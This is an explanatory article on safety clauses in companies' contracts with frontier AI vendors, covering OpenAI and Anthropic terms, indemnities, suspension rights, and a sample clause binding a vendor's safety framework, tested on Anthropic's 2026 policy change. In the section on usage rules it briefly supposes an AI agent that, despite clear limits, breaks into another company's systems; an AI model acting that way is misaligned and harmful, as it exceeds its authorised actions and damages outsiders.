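# Safety terms in companies' contracts with frontier AI vendors

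## How a company's contract with a frontier model vendor is built

Most companies that use the most capable AI models buy access from a frontier model vendor, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that develops the models, instead of running the models themselves. Their staff or software send requests to the model over the internet. The contract for that access sets the price, establishes who owns the text that goes in and comes out, restricts what the customer may do, and limits what either side owes the other if something goes wrong. Safety terms are clauses in which the vendor promises something about the dangers of the model itself, such as how it will test the model or what it will tell customers after an accident.

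Few buyers write their own terms. Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, two lawyers at the firm Goodwin, described the market about two years after ChatGPT launched, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers offered an off-the-shelf agreement to individuals and small businesses, an enterprise version to larger firms, and a negotiated deal to "just the largest customers who have specific needs". Better protection usually came at a higher price. Most buyers therefore start with the vendor's standard agreement, the published business terms that apply unless the parties sign something different.

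A buyer worried about what the models can do might ask for several changes to those terms. It could ask the vendor to commit in the contract to following its own safety framework. It could ask for notice of safety incidents, meaning events in which a model or its safeguards cause or nearly cause serious harm, whether or not anyone accesses the customer's data. It could ask for third-party evaluation, in which a body independent of the vendor tests the model or its safeguards. Because vendors alter and withdraw models during contracts, a buyer may also want advance warning, or a right to keep one fixed version for a stated time (version pinning). It may want a right to end the contract if the vendor breaks a safety promise, and evidence that the vendor is insured for harm it might cause.

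A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the safeguards it will apply when a model has them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each developer can revise its own policy. These policies interest contract drafters because they already describe, in the vendor's words, conduct that a customer might want to require. But a policy on a website does not ordinarily become a contractual duty unless the contract incorporates it.

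### The documents and which one prevails

A contract with a vendor consists of several documents, and more than one can cover the same subject. The OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025 shows how these documents fit together.

The order form sets the price, term and quantity for one customer. It can be a document that both sides sign or the web page where the customer buys. It also states any minimum commitment, which is an amount the customer promises to spend whether or not it uses the service. Service-specific terms add rules for individual products. The Services Agreement contains the general terms on payment, confidentiality, termination and liability. The incorporated policies sit below it. Incorporation by reference means that a contract names a separate document, often a web page, and makes it part of the contract, so the customer must obey text it never signed and may never have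 opened. OpenAI does this in clause 16.1 with the "OpenAI Policies", a defined term that covers the Service-Specific Terms, a Sharing and Publication Policy and the Usage Policies, which list what customers may not do with the models. The term does not cover the Preparedness Framework.

Clause 16.2 settles conflicts between these documents. The higher one wins:

1. the order form;
2. the Service-Specific Terms;
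3. the Services Agreement;
4. the OpenAI Policies.

The Service-Specific Terms appear twice in the order of precedence, once in second place and again among the policies in fourth, though a tribunal would presumably rank them second. The data processing addendum, which governs the vendor's handling of personal data, is not listed. Clause 5.3 makes it part of the contract for any customer that processes personal data through the service, and OpenAI (2025) says the current addendum "supplements, and is incorporated into" the agreement, but neither text settles which prevails if the addendum and the agreement conflict.

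A more practical problem comes from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026. These terms control if they conflict with "your Agreement", which covers the Services Agreement or any other agreement governing use of the services. An order form is part of the Services Agreement, so in a conflict over a safety clause negotiated into an order form, the buyer could rely on clause 16.2 and OpenAI on the Service Terms. The buyer's reading seems better, since clause 16.2 names order forms. It would still be prudent for the order form to state that it also prevails over the Service Terms.

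Clause 16.1 also prevents a buyer from adding its own conditions through a purchase order. Large companies normally buy by sending this form, which often carries their standard conditions, but under the clause any such conditions "will not apply to this Agreement and are null and void". OpenAI would therefore not be bound by a duty to report safety incidents that a buyer printed on its purchase orders. The clause also supersedes all earlier "communications and understandings, whether written or oral". That would include a salesperson's assurance about testing, and probably also the vendor's answers to a security questionnaire before signature, unless the parties attach them to the order form. Neither rule is unique to AI contracts. A sample software clause in the contract database Law Insider also voids purchase-order terms and gives the order form priority, although some software vendors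 give the main agreement priority unless the order form expressly provides otherwise.

An OpenAI customer's safety clause belongs in a signed order form. Customers that buy through the web page also have an order form, but OpenAI wrote all of it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate a usage policy, a policy on supported regions, service-specific terms, a data processing addendum and a price page, but again leave out the safety framework. They do not mention order forms, so an order form has no stated rank among these documents. Anthropic can update the terms on its own, but any other change needs a written amendment signed by both parties (clause M.3). Under clause M.9, the terms supersede all other understandings about the services. A side letter containing safety promises should therefore state that it amends the Commercial Terms, or Anthropic could argue that M.9 had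 displaced it. The *Service Specific Terms* control where they conflict with the Commercial Terms, so the amendment should address them too.

The OpenAI agreement now in force took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), an independent service that archives companies' terms, lists that date as the one printed on the text, which it last checked in October, and copied a header that gives 1 December 2025 as the date of the last update. OpenAI has edited the page since then, and ConductAtlas's change log (2026) shows two formatting edits in May and five modified sentences on 13 June. Clauses 16.1 and 16.2 are very probably still in the agreement. ConductAtlas' *Agreement supersedes all prior agreements* (2026) reproduces the first sentence of the entire-agreement clause from the 2026 text, and it matches the May 2025 wording as far as the excerpt runs. The version for US government buyers,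 which OpenAI publishes through a reseller and the federal procurement agency GSA approved on 30 April 2026, keeps both clauses under the same numbers and in nearly the same words. Anyone drafting against a clause number from 2025 should still check it against the January 2026 text. Anthropic's Commercial Terms are dated 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas still found that date on them on 21 October 2026.

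### Warranty, indemnity, breach and cap

A warranty is a promise that something about the product is true or will stay true. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation and otherwise supplies them "as is". Anthropic warrants that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules, but it gives no warranty about how the model behaves.

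An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from claims by outsiders. Both vendors give one for claims that their services infringe someone's intellectual property, and both extend it, with exceptions, to the model's output. Neither vendor's standard terms extend it to physical injury or to a cyberattack that a model helped someone carry out. Customers also indemnify vendors. OpenAI's customers, for example, must cover it against outsiders' claims related to the applications they build on its models.

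A material breach is a failure to perform serious enough to let the other party end the contract, and cure is the chance to fix it first. Both vendors' contracts give the breaching party thirty days to cure after the injured party sends written notice. A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other under the contract. Both vendors set it, with exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

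### Three routes to the same model

A company can buy access to a frontier model directly from the developer, through a cloud provider, or as part of another company's software. Which route it uses determines who has contractual obligations to it.

When a company buys directly from the developer, its contract is with the developer, which owes it whatever the standard agreement and the order form contain. A company may also buy through a reseller. Under the federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agency places its order with the reseller Carahsoft, but the terms of service remain an agreement with Anthropic. Under OpenAI's definitions, a document signed by the customer and a reseller counts as the order form, which takes precedence over the other contract documents. Read literally, this means that a safety clause agreed with the reseller would override OpenAI's own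 terms. OpenAI would probably resist being held to a promise it had not made, so a buyer who wants such a clause should get the developer's signature as well.

On the cloud route, a company buys access through a platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and its payments and much of its contract go to the cloud firm. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for these platforms, directs the buyer to pay its fees to the cloud firm, and also requires it to comply with the cloud firm's policies. Amazon and Google host and manage the service, and Anthropic generally has no access to what a customer does inside it. However, for models that it designates "Covered Models", Anthropic may retain customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even on a cloud platform. In March 2024, a customer using Anthropic's models on Google Cloud also entered into an agreement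 with Anthropic itself, under separate terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for that platform.

When a company buys access to a model through a cloud firm, the cloud firm can make promises about data on its own. IAPP quotes Microsoft's commitment that prompts and outputs in its Azure OpenAI service "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft can keep that promise because it runs the service. It is in a weaker position to make promises about how OpenAI tested a model before release, because OpenAI did the testing. A cloud firm can make such a commitment only if it has obtained one from the developer or is willing to bear the risk of the developer's conduct.

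The last route is less visible because the buyer may think it is buying ordinary business software. In January 2026 the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms. A ServiceNow customer's contract is with ServiceNow. In OpenAI's standard agreement that customer is an "End User", and clause 16.10 denies rights under the agreement to anyone except OpenAI and its direct customer. If ServiceNow had negotiated a duty on OpenAI to report safety incidents but kept clause 16.10, ServiceNow's customers could not enforce that duty. They would need ServiceNow to promise to pass the reports on.

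Duties pass down this chain to the end customer more easily than rights do. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts under which the end customer agrees to be bound by "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The customer thereby also accepts rules that Anthropic has not yet written. It is less clear whether Anthropic owes the customer anything under those terms, because the clause is in the customer's contract with another company.

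### Whose losses a clause covers

Safety clauses can have two quite different aims. One is to protect the buyer from losses, such as those from an outage, a leak of its data, or a lawsuit over something the model wrote. The other is to reduce large harms to people outside the contract, for example those who would suffer if a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers.

Nearly all the terms that buyers' lawyers ask for serve the buyer. The IAPP article lists the usual requests in AI addenda, the supplements that companies now attach to their software contracts. Buyers ask vendors to comply with the law, supply a system that is fit for purpose, train the customer's staff, keep logs and take steps against bias. The request most relevant to outsiders' safety is notice of any issue affecting the system's "reliability, safety or security", but the vendor has to notify only the customer.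 Vendors' own notice duties also serve the customer. OpenAI must tell a customer without undue delay about a security breach that exposes personal data it processes for that customer. The duty does not cover an attack on a third party's network unless the attack also exposes this data.

The standard contract gives outsiders some protection, but it puts the burden on the customer. OpenAI may suspend a customer whose use of the service creates a "credible risk of harm" to a third party. The customer has no comparable right to act when the risk comes from the model or from OpenAI's handling of it.

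The difference in aim also affects enforcement. Under clause 16.10 an injured outsider has no claim on the contract, so a promise made for outsiders' benefit depends on the buyer being willing to enforce it. But the buyer may lose nothing when the vendor breaks that promise. If a vendor skips a test for biological risks and no accident follows, the buyer's service still works and the buyer has little to claim in damages. A clause with this aim therefore has to rely on something other than damages, such as a duty to disclose or a right to end the contract.

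Some clauses protect both the buyer and outsiders. A right to terminate when the vendor abandons its safeguards lets the buyer end a risky dependence and gives the vendor a commercial reason to keep the safeguards. In other cases these aims conflict. Version pinning protects a buyer whose software would break if the model changed, but an absolute right to a fixed version could keep a model running after the vendor had found it dangerous. A buyer that wants continuity and also cares about outsiders would need to add a safety exception and agree with the vendor on who decides when it applies.

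## What the standard terms require of the customer

Most of the safety duties in a vendor's standard agreement fall on the customer. The customer promises that it and its users will follow the vendor's rules for using the model. If they don't, the vendor can cut off the customer's access, end the contract and recover the cost of third-party lawsuits from the customer. The vendor's promises mostly concern the customer's data and claims over intellectual property.

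### Rules on how customers use the model

Clause 3.3 of OpenAI's agreement contains nine restrictions. Several protect OpenAI's business, including bans on reverse engineering the service, trading the keys that give software access to it and, with narrow exceptions, using output to develop competing models. The restrictions most relevant to safety forbid customers to break the law or OpenAI's policies, violate other people's rights, or bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". The ban on bypassing mitigations has no exception for testing whether they work, so a customer planning its own tests would need OpenAI's written permission.

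These clauses come from the May 2025 text, but they are probably still in force. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on circumventing Usage Limits* (2026) quotes one of the nine restrictions from the July 2026 page, and the wording matches the 2025 text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) lists the same three grounds for suspension, although in a software-generated summary.

The usage policy contains the more specific rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban fraud, scams, political campaigning and academic dishonesty, among other things. They also ban the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and list thirteen such areas, including employment, credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A bank may therefore use the model to help assess loan applications, but a person must review the decisions.

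OpenAI's Service Terms add rules for particular products. Customers that generate synthetic voices from text prompts must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and customers may not use the image features to help identify a person. The newest rules concern agentic features, which carry out tasks such as purchases on the customer's behalf. The customer is responsible for the actions these features take and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

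Clause 4.3 of the Services Agreement also makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" (what the model produces) and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable for its purpose. Clause 3.2 makes it responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through software it has built on the model.

Anthropic imposes similar duties. Customers and their users may use the services only in compliance with its Usage Policy, and customers must warn their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. The Usage Policy also has stricter rules for high-risk uses. In the version that took effect in September 2025, a business offering consumers AI advice in fields such as law, healthcare or finance needed a qualified professional to review the output and had to disclose that it used AI.

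Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" about compliance with the Usage Policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the services. OpenAI's agreement has no equivalent clause. For models it designates as Covered Models, Anthropic may keep and review customers' data even if it earlier promised not to retain it. A customer that negotiated zero retention, perhaps because it handles legal or medical files, would lose that protection when it used one of these models.

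The table sets the customer's main duties, and the vendor's power to suspend, beside what the vendor owes on the same subject.

| Subject | OpenAI's customer | Anthropic's customer | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Obey the law and OpenAI's policies, and not let end users break them (3.3) | Obey the law and the Usage Policy; users must comply too (D.1, D.2) | OpenAI makes no general promise to obey the law. Anthropic promises to obey laws that apply to its provision of the services (D.1) |
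| Output | Take sole responsibility for its use and check it (4.3) | Check it and warn users about errors (D.3) | OpenAI promises that the services will match their documentation (12.1). Anthropic gives no warranty |
| Information | Report unauthorised access (3.1) | Report a compromised or attacked account; answer questions about identity and use (D.2, D.5) | OpenAI supplies a security audit report on request, once a year (5.2). Neither must answer questions about the model's safety |
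| Suspension | Accept it for breach, legal reasons or a "Security Emergency" (8.2) | Accept it when Anthropic reasonably believes that one of several grounds exists (I.3) | Reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access |
| Outsiders' claims | Cover claims related to breaches, its applications, its inputs or the output (13.2) | Cover claims related to its inputs or to prohibited use (K.2) | Both cover intellectual property claims only |

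Among the vendor duties in this table, Anthropic's promise to obey the law has the most potential to cover safety. How much it adds depends on what the law requires of AI developers.

### One breach, from detection to lawsuit

Suppose a software company sells a recruitment tool that uses an OpenAI model to score job applicants. An employer using the tool begins to reject everyone with a low score without anyone looking at the applications. Employment is one of the thirteen sensitive areas, so the employer has broken OpenAI's usage policy. The software company is also responsible for what its end users do under clause 3.2, and it promised in clause 3.3 not to permit such use.

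OpenAI first has to find out about the breach. Clause 4.2 of its agreement allows it to use customers' inputs and outputs to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, so it can monitor traffic. However, the traffic would show only applications going in and scores coming out, not whether anyone at the employer read the applications afterwards. OpenAI would more likely learn of the breach from a rejected applicant or a journalist. Anthropic would have the same difficulty, but it could use its right to request information to ask the software company how its clients make decisions.

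OpenAI could then ask the software company to act. Under clause 8.1, it may ask a customer to suspend the account of an end user who breaks the rules, and OpenAI may suspend the account if the customer does not do so promptly. This works well when staff log in to ChatGPT with individual accounts. The employer in this example probably has an account only with the software company, so OpenAI would have no employer account to suspend. It could still informally ask the software company to cut off the employer.

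If that failed, OpenAI could use clause 8.2 to limit or suspend the software company's own access. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the company first, but may act without warning to the extent reasonably necessary. A full suspension would stop the recruitment tool for every client, including those that review each application. OpenAI promises to try to keep a suspension narrow only in a Security Emergency, which the clause defines as use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of others' rights, or legal liability. The promise would not cover a policy breach that created none of these risks. The company would regain access once OpenAI had verified that the problem was fixed.

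OpenAI can also go to court. Disputes under its agreement normally go to private arbitration, but clause 15.5 exempts claims for an injunction "to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". The exemption does not cover a customer seeking an order that OpenAI keep a safety promise.

Termination takes longer, because the software company could use the thirty-day cure period to drop the client or build a review step into the tool. If it does neither and OpenAI ends the contract, clause 11.3 makes any unpaid minimum commitment due immediately. A company one year into a three-year commitment would owe the unpaid amount for all three years and could no longer use the service. OpenAI may also keep the offending inputs and outputs and share information about them as reasonably necessary to protect others from harm.

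The largest cost could come later, if rejected applicants sue OpenAI. Clause 13.2 requires the customer to pay any damages and legal costs that OpenAI owes to third parties on claims related to use that breaks the agreement, and the liability cap does not apply to these payments. The customer must also cover claims related to its applications or to "Customer Content", which includes the model's output, even if it broke no rule. The clause has no exception for harm that began with a defect in the model, so the software company would have to cover OpenAI's losses even if its clients had reviewed every job application and the applicants had sued because the model's scores were biased.

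Anthropic's terms require a narrower indemnity. Under clause K.2, the customer covers claims related to its inputs or to use that violates the Usage Policy, the service-specific terms or the restrictions in clause D.4. Anthropic could argue that a claim about biased scores relates to the applications, which are inputs. But clause K.3 removes the customer's duty to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. OpenAI's terms give customers no such exception.

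Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has violated the rules, and it "will have no liability" for the consequences. It may also suspend access for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as when serving the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs or when one of Anthropic's suppliers has cut it off. The grounds for suspension include a risk to the services themselves but do not expressly mention danger to outsiders. If a customer's use endangers other people, Anthropic could suspend the customer on that basis only if the use also broke the law, the Usage Policy or another of the rules.

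These terms can vary by customer. OpenAI omitted the customer indemnity and the right to suspend access for a breach of policy from the version of its agreement for US government buyers.

### Passing the rules down

The software company in the example could be liable to OpenAI for the employer's conduct, so it needs matching promises from the employer. Without those promises, it could have to pay OpenAI's costs and have no contractual claim against the employer that caused them.

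Vendors also directly require customers to hold their users to some rules. OpenAI's customers must require their end users to follow the disclosure rules for synthetic voices. An older set of Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock, which the software firm Contrast Security hosts on its website, required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own customers and users comply with the usage policy, so a customer could defend itself by showing that it had tried. Anthropic's current Commercial Terms have no such qualification, and the indemnity in K.2 covers violations by both the customer and its users.

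Some software firms impose more on their customers than Anthropic requires. The clause in Law Insider's database repeats, almost word for word, the warning about factual statements that Anthropic requires its customers to give. But it also binds end customers to Anthropic's current terms, including those on payment, indemnity and arbitration, which Anthropic wrote for its own customers. An employer buying recruitment software has little reason to accept them.

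Copies of the rules can also become outdated. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, hosts a printout of OpenAI's usage policies in its product documentation that shows the rules as they stood on 7 November 2025. A "most current version" clause avoids this problem, but it leaves the end customer to monitor the website of a company it may not deal with directly. A better clause would name the specific rules the end customer must follow and require the software firm to send the customer any changes.

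### How common these terms are

Between January and March 2023, Lilian Edwards and colleagues ran a pilot study of the terms of a sample of generative AI providers, concentrating on copyright and data protection. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as search engines and social networks do, although the providers' own models generate the content. Clause 4.3 of OpenAI's agreement still follows that pattern. The vendors' indemnities for infringing output depart from it, but only for intellectual property.

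*Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) is a larger survey of 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as European and Chinese companies such as Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It covers commercial and consumer terms for customers in the UK and the rest of Europe, and compares them on acceptable use, providers' duties, liability for breach, termination and dispute resolution. Because it includes only standard terms for chat services, the survey is better evidence of what a buyer gets by accepting them than of what a large company could negotiate.

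Michels and colleagues also assess the contracts under English and EU law, including consumer protection law and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply Irish law to business customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and Californian law to nearly everyone else. A tribunal might therefore enforce a clause against a customer in Texas but limit it for one in Berlin.

ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* gives a broader but cruder count, classing Anthropic's suspension clause with similar provisions on 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The category is loose, and its examples include a health company's right to cancel memberships and a video generator's refusal to process a child's data without evidence of consent. The count suggests that one-sided powers to cut off users are normal in online terms, and that AI vendors largely adopted them from ordinary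 internet contracts. It gives little indication of how many AI vendors limit those powers.

### Usage rules as a safety measure

Vendors have a reasonable case that these duties make the public safer. OpenAI describes its usage policies as "just one way we set clear expectations" within a "broader safety ecosystem". When a developer releases a model, it cannot know what each customer will build with it. The same answer about drug doses could be harmless in a pharmacology course and dangerous in an app that advises patients. The customer chooses the application, so it is often in the best position to add a human reviewer or block a risky use.

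Outsiders benefit from such rules even though they cannot enforce them. In the recruitment example, the rule that a person must review each application protects applicants, who have no contract with anyone involved. The vendor can enforce the rule quickly because it can suspend access without a court order. Customers also have a financial reason to comply, because under the Service Terms OpenAI will not cover a claim that output infringed someone's rights if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

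An indemnity most effectively deters companies with assets and a reputation to protect. It will not deter someone who opens an account with a stolen card to write malicious software. To stop that person, the vendor has to monitor and suspend accounts, or withhold its riskiest capabilities from unverified customers. Anthropic's terms allow it to restrict access through optional programs, which limit certain models and capabilities to customers that have applied and accepted any extra conditions.

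But these rules govern only what customers and their users do. Nothing in clause 3.3 or the usage policies controls how OpenAI trains a model, which dangerous capabilities it tests for, or what results would stop a release. If OpenAI skipped a test described in its own safety framework, a customer would struggle to find a clause of the standard agreement that OpenAI had broken. If Anthropic skipped such a test, its promise to obey the law would help its customers only where a law required the test.

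The gap matters most for agents, because an agent can cause harm without the customer intending it. Suppose a customer gives an agent clear instructions and sensible limits, and the agent breaks into another company's systems anyway. Under the Service Terms, the customer is responsible for what the agent did. OpenAI could treat this as a Security Emergency and suspend the customer's access. If the other company sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay under clause 13.2. The standard terms do not require OpenAI to tell the customer how it had tested the agent before release, or whether other customers had reported the same behaviour.

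## Making the vendor's published safety framework a contract promise

A buyer that wants a say over how the vendor tests and releases its models can start from the vendor's safety framework, since the vendor will find it harder to reject its own wording than the buyer's. But the buyer must explicitly write that wording into the contract.

### Why publication creates no contractual duty

OpenAI's agreement incorporates a closed list of policies, and the Preparedness Framework is not on it. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appears to match the archived *Business terms* (2023), also incorporated "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". A customer could have argued that this wording covered a published safety framework. The closed list removed that argument, but it also meant customers did not have to obey guidelines that the contract did not name.

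The entire-agreement clause, 16.1, would also displace a framework that was on OpenAI's website when the customer signed. It does not supersede a framework that OpenAI publishes later, but no other clause makes the later text binding. A customer that relied on a statement OpenAI knew to be false might still have a claim for fraud, but not if OpenAI meant what it published and later changed its mind.

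A buyer's lawyer might also argue that the Preparedness Framework is covered by clause 12.1, in which OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, but this argument is too weak to rely on. In its favor, the agreement defines documentation to include documentation that OpenAI "otherwise makes publicly available", the framework is public, and tribunals in California can read an unclear term against the company that drafted it. However, the warranty concerns how the services perform, whereas the framework mostly concerns how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. A published description of a particular model's safeguards would fit the warranty better. Anthropic's customers cannot make the argument at all, because Anthropic gives no such warranty. Clause M.6 of its terms also provides that neither party counts as the drafter.

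Anthropic's Commercial Terms also leave out its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which would make a poor contract term without editing. In version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and describes some of its safety goals as "not hard commitments", so incorporating it unedited would not make those goals binding.

Google's business customers mostly buy its Gemini models through Google Cloud, whose agreement also relies on linked documents, such as an acceptable use policy and service-specific terms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is not known to be among them. Before signing, a buyer should check the linked documents for the framework's name and, if it does not appear, assume the framework is not binding.

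Buyers also need to check which company is making the promise. A customer in the European Economic Area contracts with Anthropic Ireland or OpenAI Ireland, while the American parent decides how to train and test the models. If only the Irish company promised to follow the framework, the parent could depart from it and the Irish company could argue that it had done nothing wrong. The clause should make the contracting company responsible for its affiliates' conduct as well.

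### Two promises OpenAI already makes about separate documents

Two clauses in OpenAI's agreement hold the company to the contents of another document. Neither concerns dangerous capabilities, but both show that OpenAI can accept this kind of duty.

OpenAI promises in clause 5.1 to comply with its *Security Measures*, a document that covers ordinary information security, including software patches, logs and limits on which employees can reach customer data. OpenAI may update the document. If an update "materially diminishes" the security features of the services "taken as a whole", the customer may end the agreement by giving written notice within five business days of the update.

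The mechanism is useful, but the details favour OpenAI. The clause does not require OpenAI to tell customers when it updates the document, although clause 2.3 does require an email when an update materially reduces what the services can do. A customer would have to check the document every week to be sure of acting in time. The phrase "taken as a whole" also allows OpenAI to remove one protection and point to another that it has added. OpenAI accepted a better deadline for US government buyers, whose five days run from when they become aware of the update. Commercial buyers can cite that wording.

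Clause 5.1 also does not make clear what a customer owes if it terminates. Only a customer that terminates "for cause" is excused from paying the rest of its minimum commitment, and the agreement does not define that phrase. OpenAI could argue that a customer leaving under 5.1 has no cause, because the contract allowed the update. A buyer that copies this mechanism for a safety framework should state in the contract that it will owe nothing for the remaining term if it terminates.

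Clause 13.1 offers stronger protection. It includes in the agreement certain indemnities from the Service-Specific Terms as they stood on the day the agreement took effect, and OpenAI "may not materially reduce" the customer's protection without the customer's written consent. OpenAI can still improve the indemnities at any time and rewrite the web page for other customers.

OpenAI can easily make that promise because an indemnity is a payment to one customer, and it could owe one customer more than another without changing its products. A safety framework governs decisions about models that all customers share, so a right of consent would let any one customer veto a change for everyone. Vendors are unlikely to agree to that. A better safety clause would use the standard in 13.1, with the text in force on the contract's first day as a minimum, and the remedy in 5.1, with a right to leave.

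Both clauses come from the May 2025 text. They also appear in the April 2026 government version, so they are probably still in the commercial agreement now in force. ConductAtlas found the similar exit right in clause 2.3, with its five-day limit, in the commercial text it captured in August 2026.

### Four ways to bind the framework

The simplest method is a warranty of compliance, in which the vendor promises to follow its safety framework. Vendors will usually want to promise compliance with the framework "as updated from time to time". Under that wording, a vendor breaches the contract if it ignores its current policy, but it can amend the policy first and then do what the old text prohibited. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each change on or before the date it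 takes effect. Customers might therefore not learn of a change until the day it begins to apply.

Attaching a fixed version to the order form solves that problem. The attached text becomes part of the highest-ranking document in OpenAI's order of precedence, and OpenAI can no longer alter the promise by editing a web page. OpenAI's definition of its policies already ties each customer to the versions in force at signature or renewal. But a safety framework goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's (2026) version history begins in September 2023, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. That makes nine versions in under three years, five of them since late February 2026. A vendor that attached the current text to every new order form would soon owe different customers different duties over the same models.

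A buyer could instead ask the vendor to promise not to weaken the framework. The vendor could then change anything, provided that the customer's protection does not fall below its level when the contract was signed. Clause 13.1 takes this approach, which depends on the parties agreeing how to tell when a change weakens the framework.

A notice-and-exit clause lets the vendor weaken the framework but requires it to warn the customer, who can then leave without penalty. A vendor should find this easiest to accept because it keeps control of its policy. The buyer gets less protection, since the weaker policy still takes effect. The clause affects the vendor's conduct only if enough customers have this right and the vendor believes they would leave.

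### A sample clause

These methods work better together. The following clause attaches a version of the framework, requires the vendor to comply with it, and allows changes. If a change weakens particular commitments, the customer gets notice and can end the contract. A schedule to the order form would quote each of those commitments from the framework.

> (1) "Framework" means the safety framework attached to this Order Form, with any changes Vendor makes in line with this clause, and any document that replaces it. Vendor will comply with the Framework in all material respects and will ensure that its affiliates do so. (2) Vendor may strengthen the Framework at any time. Vendor will give Customer at least 30 days' written notice before it removes or weakens a commitment listed in the Schedule. (3) A change weakens a commitment if it allows Vendor to do what the commitment prohibited or to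 omit what it required, unless Vendor shows that the change does not increase the risk from Vendor's own models. (4) Customer may end this Order Form within 90 days after receiving the notice or, if Vendor gives none, after learning of the change. Customer will then not owe any unpaid minimum commitment, and Vendor will refund prepaid fees for unused services. (5) Each year an officer of Vendor will certify to Customer whether Vendor has complied with subclause (1) and describe every material departure. (6) This clause prevails over all other terms between the parties, including terms Vendor publishes later.

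A buyer dealing with Anthropic should put the same text in a signed amendment to the Commercial Terms.

### Testing the clause on Anthropic's 2026 policy change

Anthropic changed its policy substantially on 24 February 2026, which provides a real case for testing the clause. The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic described versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor updates.

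Version 3.0 withdrew the unconditional commitment. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from the measures it believes the whole industry should take, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It promises to delay its own work in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

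Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers, and if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version requires regular Risk Reports on its models, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of the reports in some circumstances.

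Suppose a hospital group signed a three-year contract with Anthropic in June 2025, with a minimum commitment and with version 2.2 of the policy as the baseline. Its protection in February 2026 would depend on which method its lawyers had chosen.

| Term in the contract | Effect when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Warranty to comply with the policy as updated | No breach. Anthropic's duty becomes a duty to follow version 3.0 |
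| Version 2.2 attached, with a duty to comply | No breach yet. Anthropic breaks the contract only if it goes ahead where version 2.2 required it to stop |
| Promise not to weaken the policy | Arguable breach on 24 February 2026, even if no model has crossed a threshold |
| Notice and a right to leave | No breach if Anthropic gives notice, and the hospital group may leave |

The second row matters because Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". A hospital group relying only on the attached text would have had to wait for that situation to arise, and probably would not have known when it did.

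Under the sample clause, Anthropic would have had to notify the hospital group by 25 January, thirty days before the new version took effect. The group would then have had until 25 April to decide. Under clause 5.1, it would have had until 3 March to notice a complete rewrite, understand it and get a decision from management.

Under a test based on the policy "taken as a whole", Anthropic could reasonably have argued that the new policy was no weaker, citing the Risk Reports and outside review. The sample clause avoids that dispute by comparing individual commitments. Version 2.2 prohibited Anthropic from going ahead without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 allows it to do so in some circumstances, so the change weakened that commitment.

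Paragraph 3 is limited to the risk from the vendor's own models, to meet the second argument, that a lone pause would not make the world safer. That argument may be correct as policy, but Anthropic itself wrote that its earlier policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Without the words "from Vendor's own models", the parties would have had to argue before an arbitrator about how competitors respond to a pause.

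Even then, the clause would only have let the hospital group leave, not restored the pledge. A customer on Anthropic's standard terms with no minimum commitment would mainly have gained the warning, since clause I.2 already allows customers to terminate at any time for convenience.

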